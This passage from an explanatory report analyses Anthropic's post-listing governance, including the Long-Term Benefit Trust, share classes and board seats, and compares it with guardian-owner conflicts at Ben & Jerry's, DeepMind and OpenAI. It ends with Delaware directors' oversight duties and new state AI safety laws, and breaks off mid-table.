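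Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only Shah remains. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 and had left by late October.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They appoint new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. The notice gives the company time to argue against a candidate, but the trustees make the choice. This keeps shareholders from filling the trust with their allies. But if most of the trustees do their job badly, those same trustees would normally decide whether to replace them.

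According to loops, the trust had chosen three of the directors on the board in October: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since May, when the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps left. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the board's chair; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

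With one seat empty, the trust's directors and the other directors held three seats each. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie. So for at least five months in 2026, the trust's directors were not a majority of the board, even though the trust had the right to elect one.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes until the company prepared to list. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the change was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Since the listing, the classes have worked like this:

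| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
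| T | The LTBT, which has the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most other shareholder questions. The founders win this vote whenever most of them agree. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

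If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. For example, if Class A holders favour a proposal by 60% to 40%, the founders' 50.1% splits the same way and the proposal passes. Public investors can therefore decide a question only when the founders are divided.

Investors no longer have a reserved board seat, and some of the largest have no general vote. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, both in Class N shares. Their influence comes from contracts. As Anthropic's suppliers and financiers, such companies have a say over when it can draw on promised money and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Rijo found in the October filing that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

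Zinner adds that the existence of such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But a revenue target could make caution more expensive. If delaying a model made Anthropic miss the target, the company might lose some funding as well as the sales, and the trustees could not solve that problem by voting.

### The fourth seat

The trust can fill three of its four seats with whomever it likes, but the fourth belongs to a "designated" director. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report of a TechCrunch article, explains that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this seat and put the question to an employee vote. The committee can do the same if the trustees try to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct.

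Suppose the trustees choose a safety researcher who wants Anthropic to release models much more slowly. If they put her in one of the first three seats, she joins the board. If they choose her for the designated seat, the committee can object, and then she joins only if the employees support her. Otherwise, the trustees have to find somebody else. The committee cannot fill the seat with its own candidate, but it may be able to keep it empty for a while.

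Three directors are one short of a majority on a board of seven, so the trust needs the support of either the committee or the employees to control the board. The committee is not independent of management, because Daniela Amodei sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts a "controlled company". *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust's power, which was meant to keep the board independent of shareholders, has therefore also allowed an executive to help vet directors.

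There is a reasonable case for letting employees vote on the directors the trustees choose. They know more about Anthropic's models than outside investors do, and some would notice if the trustees chose someone unfit for the job or close to a rival company. But employees work for the executives, and those who own shares would gain from higher profits, so a director who promised to delay a lucrative model might have trouble winning their votes.

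### Could the trust's directors dismiss the chief executive?

If Anthropic's board decides by simple majority, the four directors elected by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei without anyone else's support. In October 2026, one of those four seats was vacant, so the remaining three would have needed another director's vote, because a 3–3 tie would have left the deciding vote to Amodei.

The trustees cannot order the directors to dismiss Amodei, because directors have to use their own judgment. The trustees can, however, replace directors they disagree with. If all four of their directors supported Amodei, the trustees could replace three of them with his critics, but he would still keep his job by four votes to three, with the designated director providing the fourth vote in his favor.

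To go further, the trustees would have to remove the designated director too. The committee could then call an employee vote, in effect on whether to keep the chief executive. So the trust can probably force him out if the designated director or the staff turn against him, but it would struggle if they all supported him.

Even after losing the job, Amodei would keep his board seat for as long as the founders wanted, because they control the vote on it. His sister would also still be a director. The new chief executive would have to work with both of them, and perhaps with employees threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

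### Unhappy shareholders and tempting offers

Investors may well become impatient. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years as a listed company asking them for patience while it burns through billions of dollars. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) expects the listing to increase the pressure on the company's unusual structure.

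If every Class A shareholder wanted to remove a trust-elected director who kept voting to delay new models, they would have no vote on the matter, nor would the founders through their Class F share. The shareholders could complain to the trustees or sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and keep staff. Delaware law generally lets shareholders as a whole remove a director for serious misconduct, even one elected by a special class, but delaying a model because it looks dangerous is not misconduct.

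A takeover bid is different because the founders have a vote. A merger normally needs approval from the board and then the shareholders. If the trust's four directors think the buyer is reckless, the balancing duty lets them refuse even a high price. If they want to accept, the founders can still block the deal with their 50.1%. The trustees would not vote on it.

A buyer could try to bypass the board by offering to buy shares directly from their owners. But it might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on Class A shares and still be unable to elect any directors. As long as most of the founders voted together, they would elect three directors and the trust would elect the other four.

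The founders have more reason than the trustees to be tempted by a high price. At the listing price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion. An offer 50% higher would add about $10 billion for each founder, or about $2 billion after the 80% that each has pledged to charity, while the trustees would gain nothing. If the founders wanted to sell to a dangerous buyer, the directors elected by the trust would be the main obstacle.

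### Who can abolish the trust?

In 2023, Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to come through agreement between the trustees and the board or the shareholders. But it added "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained board seats. Anthropic argued that the trust was an experiment and that the company might need to correct mistakes in its design.

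The obvious objection was that investors could abolish a trust meant to resist them. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined an earlier charter and found the voting thresholds for changing the trust. It described the absence of anything worse as somewhat reassuring, but concluded that all its concerns still stood in some form.

loops found that the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 contained no way for the other shareholders to override the trust. The charter allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October.

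Trustees have to follow the agreement that created their trust. If shareholders can rewrite that agreement, they may be able to replace the trustees, or tell them how to vote the Class T share, without amending the charter. The charter's protections therefore depend on those in the agreement.

The listing has weakened outside investors in any such fight. They have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot win even a simple majority on any question put to that vote if the founders unite against them. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October filing, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

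On that reading, people inside the company can now overrule the trust. This is an improvement if the main danger is impatient investors, but it helps little if the founders and staff have convinced themselves that a model is safe and the trustees disagree, which is when an independent body would be most useful.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share disappearing or passing to somebody with no commitment to the mission. According to KSL, it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but nobody independent of the shareholders would choose the directors.

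### When the founders leave

The Class F share ends after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company. Lichtenberg points out that until then, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have an equal say over the controlling vote.

After that, Class A shareholders will decide general questions by themselves and elect the three directors whom the founders elect now. The trust will still elect the other four, because the Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trustees, a handful of people who choose their own successors, would then have more power over the company than anyone else, with no founders to oppose them.

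The board will also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats come up for election each year. Companies once used this arrangement widely to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American ones have switched to electing every director annually.

While the trust exists, a hostile buyer could never win more than three of the seven board seats, so the staggered terms add little protection. They matter more if the trust no longer exists, because a buyer with most of the votes would then need at least two annual elections to win a majority of the board. That would give the existing directors about a year to look for another buyer or persuade a regulator to step in.

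### The shares set aside for the public

Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. If Anthropic becomes more valuable, the fund will have more to give away, so people who own no shares could receive part of the gains.

The fund is poor insurance, though. In the hypothetical AI accident that costs outsiders $5 trillion, $70 billion would cover 1.4% of the damage. The fund would have less than that, because its shares would lose most of their value in the accident.

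The fund also gives the public no control, because it cannot use Class N shares to help elect a more cautious board. If the fund sells a share to an unaffiliated buyer, the share converts to Class A, which gives the buyer, not the fund, a vote.

The founders' pledge is larger. Eighty per cent of seven holdings of 240 million shares each is about 1.3 billion shares, worth roughly $112 billion at the listing price. Keeping the pledge would reduce the founders' financial interest in rushing a product to market. It would hardly affect their power, since the Class F share carries its 50.1% no matter how few other shares they own. Anthropic has already moved its 5% into the fund, but the founders have yet to give most of what they pledged.

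### How independent is the trust?

Critics disagree about whether the trust has too much power or too little. In Fortune (2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried objects to guardians who can do great damage to a company's owners and whom the owners cannot easily remove. AI Lab Watch worries that shareholders can remove Anthropic's guardians too easily. Anthropic's design is a compromise in which the trust can resist ordinary shareholders, but the committee and the employees can check it if it behaves strangely.

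The compromise would be easier to judge if Anthropic had published the trust agreement from the start. Without knowing who can overrule the trust, investors cannot tell how likely it is to hurt returns, and the public cannot tell how well the trust protects them. Keeping the trustees' possible board picks secret would be understandable, but it is harder to see what harm would come from publishing the rules for dissolving the trust. Bilanz was still calling the trust opaque in the week before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

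The vacancies are a more practical weakness. A trust that leaves one of four board seats empty loses its majority, even if the charter entitles it to one. Finding a director who understands AI, has no financial conflicts of interest and is willing to confront a famous chief executive may well take months. But the trustees could keep a list of candidates, and Anthropic could reduce the damage by barring the chief executive from breaking ties while the trust has a seat to fill.

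Another common complaint concerns the trustees' expertise. According to Anthropic's October filing, the trust is meant to have trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees then serving covered the last three fields well, but none had made a career in AI safety research, as Christiano had. Mowshowitz describes the LTBT as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

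That matters less if the trustees' only job is to choose directors. Bernanke does not need to know how to test a model to recognise a director who asks hard questions about the tests. But somebody has to notice when a director is asking the wrong questions, and the directors the trust has chosen have also mostly run large companies. Two of them, Liddell and Narasimhan, make up the board's safety and risk committee. The vacant seat on the trust and the one on the board each gave the trustees a chance to add a specialist.

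Anthropic defends the founders' power by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They know the technology, and they have pledged most of their wealth to charity. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quicker returns, but notes that it also concentrates authority in a small group.

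The founders could use their votes to block a sale if the trustees became reckless or fell under a buyer's influence, and the trust could elect directors to restrain the founders if they became reckless. The trust's power is the weaker protection because the founders need nobody's permission to use their 50.1%, while the trustees can lose their majority on the board if a committee that includes a founder objects to one candidate and the company's employees agree.

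## What happened when guardians of a mission clashed with owners or staff?

At Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, mission guardians used their formal powers against the people who owned or ran the company, and nearly all of them lost their seats. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for legal independence and never got it. In each case, the other side controlled money or staff the company needed.

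### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream company, in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. The conglomerate Unilever bought it in 2000 after agreeing to an unusual division of power. Fried and Reiter (2026) reconstruct that division from the contracts in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. Independent directors held nine of the board's eleven seats. They chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. They had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and its brand, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way they reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who managed all the staff.

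For twenty years the two sides mostly kept their arguments private. The directors say they won at least one. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept it open after the board objected that the closure would devastate the local economy.

The dispute that became public was about Israel. Avi Zinger, a businessman there, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, including in territory that Israel has occupied since 1967. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger could hardly comply, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

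The announcement also promised that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, whose staff ran the website, had added that sentence without the independent directors' agreement, so the directors sent their own statement to NBC.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by handing over the Israeli business, along with the brand's Hebrew name and the right to register an Arabic one. Zinger therefore no longer needed a licence that the directors could refuse. The directors sued Unilever but settled in December, before any court had decided whether the transfer broke the merger agreement.

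As part of that settlement, Unilever promised money for human rights groups and Palestinian almond farmers. A second lawsuit, in November 2024, accused Unilever of withholding the money and blocking the company's statements about Gaza. Unilever denied censoring anyone.

In December 2025 Unilever finished turning its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. As the new owner of Ben & Jerry's, Magnum limited the brand's independent directors to nine years in office, including years already served. That disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board.

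Federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of the second lawsuit in August 2026. He found that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who sits on the board, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules. But if the owner breaks the agreement by appointing or blocking a director, they may be unable to enforce their contractual right to choose their successors.

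Days later the company named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the appointments were improper and part of an attempt to undermine the social mission. A company spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) reported that the old foundation had already warned it might have to stop operating unless the owner, Magnum, restored its funding. Magnum said it was firmly committed to paying.

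Mittal is suing both companies for defamation, saying they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum has accused her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. The founders asked for two conditions, an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. In 2019 the Economist's magazine 1843 reported that the two companies had signed an agreement giving the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Google never published the agreement or named the board's members, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board could have enforced it.

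The founders wanted more than that. According to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report, they negotiated for years for a separate legal structure, and considered one that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's managers told the staff in April 2021. A council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

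DeepMind's founders had no formal power to make Google's parent company agree, since it owned all of DeepMind's shares and paid its bills. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent wrote off a debt of £1.1 billion. The founders could have resigned and taken colleagues with them, but a new laboratory would have needed another rich backer to pay for computers, who might also have wanted control.

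In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, tying DeepMind more closely to Google's products. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the founder who still runs DeepMind, co-wrote the article defending the new policy. An independent DeepMind might therefore have made the same change, though its guardians would have had a chance to refuse.

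### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole organisation and could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors. On Friday 17 November, four of them dismissed Sam Altman and removed him from the board. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion, heard about it a few minutes beforehand. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigned in protest. By Monday about 700 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Altman had his job back by Wednesday, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

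The board said in its statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. More detail emerged in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which ended with the judge dismissing Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, testified that he had spent a year collecting evidence of dishonesty. The resulting document was 52 pages long, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that another of the four, the researcher Helen Toner, said there was no single cause but a pattern in Altman's behaviour, involving his honesty and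 his resistance to the board's oversight.

Tasha McCauley, who also voted for the dismissal, said she had joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure could resist investors, but that the structure depended on managers keeping the board informed. She said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced him, testified that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

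Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Sutskever and Murati have since founded competing companies, and Toner and McCauley have reputations to defend. But their testimony is consistent with what the board said in 2023, before anyone knew how the episode would end.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal and published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the lawyers found that the old board and Altman had lost trust in each other, and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They criticised the directors for acting hastily,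 without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. OpenAI has not published the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

Distrust of a chief executive is harder to separate from concerns about safety than the summary suggests. Part-time directors learn about most risks from the chief executive, so if they can't believe him, they can't judge whether the company's products are safe.

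### What staff and Microsoft could threaten

Employees stood to lose a lot of money when the board dismissed Altman, because they were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors led by Thrive Capital. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites reports that investors were pulling out of such deals and considering writing their OpenAI shares down to zero. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

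Microsoft made it much safer for employees to threaten to leave by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there and assuring every OpenAI employee of a job. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, it had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire them, according to The American Bazaar. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk or starting their own company, saying "We wanted to hang on to the band," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

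OpenAI also ran on Microsoft's computers, and much of Microsoft's investment reportedly consisted of credits for using them. Altman had told an interviewer a few months earlier that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Nobody has shown that Microsoft threatened to do so in November, but any director planning for OpenAI's future without Altman had to consider the possibility.

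During the crisis Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One of them replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. In principle that was right, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company. But because of Microsoft's offer, if OpenAI had been destroyed, most of its staff would have continued the same work under Altman at a company with no charitable mission.

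Sutskever changed sides. He signed the employees' letter and later testified that he had done so to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

Microsoft also had some influence over who joined the new board. Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders asked for his opinion, and that he objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later became a director. GeekWire reported that he argued the board could have ignored him. It could have, but it was choosing its members just after Microsoft had offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees.

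### Did the money decide it?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains the board's defeat by pointing to "superstakeholders", the engineers and suppliers who own a share of a company's future profits. Young companies pay them partly in shares because cash is short. An employee who receives only a salary usually prefers a stable company because she could lose her job if a gamble fails, but owning shares gives her a reason to want the gamble. A hypothetical engineer with a $400,000 salary and $4 million in shares would lose as much from a delay that cut the share price by a tenth as from a year without pay. AI engineers also have less reason to fear losing their jobs, since other companies are eager to hire them.

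OpenAI's protections failed even though investors had no vote, because the structure kept shareholders from removing the directors but could not make employees stay or guarantee access to another company's computers. Microsoft had a lot of money at stake. A January 2023 memo to its board projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, as GeekWire reported from the trial.

It is harder to establish whether greed moved the employees. About nine in ten signed the letter, so the signatures do not separate those who had valuable shares from those who had few. Many may have signed because they admired Altman, wanted to save their colleagues' jobs, or thought it unfair to dismiss someone without giving examples of what he had done. Murati signed despite her own complaints about him. The chapter's account of what happened is explicitly speculative.

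The argument about superstakeholders explains very little of what happened at Ben & Jerry's. Unilever was an ordinary owner, and much of the pressure on it came from politicians and state pension funds that objected to a boycott. At DeepMind, people inside the company asked for protection from Google, its owner. Both cases still support the chapter's point about dependence. Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's staff and budget, and Google paid for DeepMind's research, so each owner could get its way whether or not any employee cared about profit.

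The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But it notes that whoever measures safety would have great power over people's pay, and that share awards usually depend on about three years' performance, while some AI risks may take decades to appear. Another suggestion is to raise money through a cheap loan that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission, so existing owners would lose part of their stake if they gave in to commercial pressure. But AI companies need enormous sums, and few lenders would accept a low return for the sake of the mission.

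### Can guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter worry that mission guardians will resist commercial pressure too strongly, whereas most critics expect them to give in. They call guardians "agents without principals" because guardians act on behalf of society but answer to nobody. A goal such as benefiting humanity is also too vague for a company to reward guardians for achieving it. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may both harm investors and set back their own mission. They call this "double trouble" and say it happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to one of these disputes.

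Ben & Jerry's is their better example. The independent directors tried to end Zinger's sales but gave Unilever a reason to make them permanent. Without those directors, though, Unilever would probably have renewed Zinger's licence and the ice cream would have stayed on sale, so they did their cause limited damage. They also won some money for Palestinian farmers.

The harm to Unilever's investors is also hard to measure. Fried and Reiter mention that the company lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement. But Unilever published disappointing results then too, and according to the headline of the news report they cite, rising commodity prices were to blame. Fried and Reiter also note that Unilever's chief executive left during the dispute, but the headline they cite for his departure mentions a failed deal and the arrival of an activist investor. The lawsuits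 and the states' sales of securities were real costs, but probably much smaller.

Fried and Reiter add that the directors stretched their mission, which had concentrated on issues such as sustainable farming and was supposed to be "nonpartisan". But the mission statement also includes eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", which a director could easily apply to the West Bank. Because the words support both readings, nobody could say with confidence when the guardians had gone too far, which supports Fried and Reiter's wider argument.

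OpenAI's board came close to wiping out the investors' money when it dismissed Sam Altman. Altman returned, while Sutskever and Murati eventually left. Rosie Campbell, whose team prepared for the risks of advanced AI, testified that OpenAI disbanded it and another safety group in 2024, and that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Fried and Reiter conclude that the dismissal may have made OpenAI less safe.

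That is possible, but other evidence suggests otherwise. Within three months, investors who kept their shares had recovered, and the company was worth nearly three times as much as the year before. OpenAI has since gained a safety committee that can halt releases. The teams might have closed even if the board had never challenged Altman, since Campbell had for years watched the company move from research towards products.

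Fried and Reiter doubt that directors chosen by investors would have caused such a crisis. They are probably right about how the board handled the dismissal, because investors' representatives would have consulted Microsoft. But if the WilmerHale summary is correct that the dispute was about trust, an ordinary board might have dismissed a chief executive for the same reason. David Schizer, Musk's paid expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit's board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive.

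Fried and Reiter's theory does not apply to DeepMind because the company's founders never got guardians who could override Google. DeepMind is instead an example of an owner avoiding a public fight and making the final decision itself. Only two companies have had guardians whom investors could not remove, too few to show how often such guardians do more harm than good.

Fried and Reiter recommend a "kill switch" like the one in Anthropic's original design, which let a large majority of shareholders remove the trust. They accept that a guardian that investors can dismiss is more likely to do too little.

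### What the guardians' defenders say

Toner said soon after leaving the board that the directors had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, which comes before its other interests. In a 2024 podcast she defended their secrecy, saying they had expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plan. This answers part of WilmerHale's criticism, since an inquiry that Altman knew about would have given him time to rally staff and investors. But he was still able to rally them afterwards. The directors could have prepared examples of his conduct to give the employees, and chosen a successor who would stay on their side. Murati, their first choice, signed the letter against them within days.

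Cohen defends Ben & Jerry's old board on different grounds. He told Wells-Spackman that the issue is whether the company will keep taking positions "that not everybody agrees with". On this view, an independent director's job sometimes includes a costly dispute with the owner, because an owner needs no persuading to support a popular cause. The argument supports a company's right to speak better than it supports its decision to end someone else's business.

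Toner and McCauley themselves do not think guardians are enough. They argued in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit, and they called for government regulation. Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can protect the public, because competitors will take the profitable opportunities those companies give up.

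Even so, Fried and Reiter do not claim that society would be better off without OpenAI's guardians, since AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity. Suppose a fight between guardians and owners costs investors $10 billion, and an AI accident would cost outsiders $5 trillion. The fight is worth having if it reduces the chance of the accident by more than 0.2 percentage points. In 2023 OpenAI's directors could not have reduced the risk even that much by holding out if the engineers had moved to Microsoft and continued their work there.

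## What must directors do to oversee dangerous AI systems?

Tasha McCauley complained that OpenAI's old structure worked only if managers kept the board informed. Every board depends on managers for information, and Delaware's duty of oversight requires directors, at a minimum, to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention and to act on its warnings. This standard is low. Shareholders can sometimes use it against a board that never looked at a danger, but hardly ever against one that considered the danger and decided to take the risk.

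### From kickbacks to ice cream

Lawyers often call directors' duty to oversee their company the Caremark duty, after a health-care company that paid about $250 million in the 1990s to settle accusations that it had paid doctors to send it patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In *Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen of Delaware's Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system. He thought that only a sustained or systematic failure would make them liable, and called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win on. He approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing.

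The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Under the ruling, a shareholder can win by proving that the directors made no effort to set up a reporting system, or that they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Either way, the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a compliance department that reported to them regularly, even though the system had failed to catch the problem.

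The court classed such a failure as disloyalty, so a company's charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for it. But the shareholder must also show that the failure harmed the company. Harm to outsiders counts only as far as it costs the company money, through fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

Judges dismissed most of these claims early until a case about Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker. In 2015 bacteria in its products killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, laid off more than a third of its workers and needed emergency money from an investor. It had food-safety manuals, and government inspectors visited its factories. But according to the shareholder who sued, no board committee dealt with food safety, managers had no instructions to report on it to the board, and board minutes showed no regular discussion of it, even while managers were receiving test results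 that showed contamination.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. The court considered food safety "mission critical" because Blue Bell made only ice cream. It rejected the idea that managers' efforts to follow the regulations could replace the directors' oversight. The case later settled for $60 million.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that managers raised the subject only when they chose to. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a problem for the company's reputation and did not seriously consider grounding the aircraft until after the second. The judge found that these facts, if true, could satisfy both tests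 in *Stone v. Ritter*. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so a judge could easily regard the safety of their models as mission critical. A shareholder of Alphabet or Meta would find that harder to argue, because those companies earn most of their money from advertising.

### Why lawful risks are different

Most successful oversight claims involve a company that broke the law or a product that safety rules closely regulate. Directors may not let a company break the law, but they have wide discretion over lawful risks, because shareholders invest partly so that companies will take such risks. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the American housing market. Investors had lost billions, but the court refused to hold directors liable under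 the duty of oversight for misjudging a business risk.

SolarWinds is a closer comparison for an AI company. Hackers hid malicious code in its software, and as many as 18,000 customers, including parts of the US government, installed it. One board committee had received a briefing on cybersecurity, but the full board allegedly heard nothing about it for nearly two years before the attack became public. The court accepted that cybersecurity was critical to such a company. It still dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit in 2022 because they had not shown that SolarWinds broke the law or that the directors had acted in bad faith.

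Suppose an AI company promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The law might treat three boards very differently:

- Managers skip the test, and the first board never finds out because it has never asked for any reports on safety. This board resembles Blue Bell's.
- The second board receives a memo about the skipped test and does nothing. If the law required the test, a shareholder has a strong claim.
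- Managers run the test and tell the third board that the model adds a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe. The directors discuss it for an afternoon and approve the release. They have probably done everything the duty of oversight requires.

The third board may have made the most dangerous decision, but judges would review it under the lenient business judgment rule or, if the company is a public benefit corporation, under the equally lenient test for the balancing duty.

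The second case also gives directors a reason to avoid detailed warnings, which make it easier to prove later that they knew. A board cannot safely avoid all reports, but it could prefer reassuring summaries to raw test results. Delaware law reduces this problem a little by extending the duty to senior managers. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, Laster held that officers must report upwards any serious warnings in their own area. This duty would presumably apply to an AI company's head of safety.

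### What the new AI laws add

A law that requires safety work can turn a lawful business risk into a possible breach of the law, which is where the duty of oversight has the most force. Three such laws now cover the largest AI developers:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main demands on the largest developers | Role for the board | Highest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Directors must receive employees' safety disclosures every quarter | $1 million per violation |
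| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a similar framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | None specified | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
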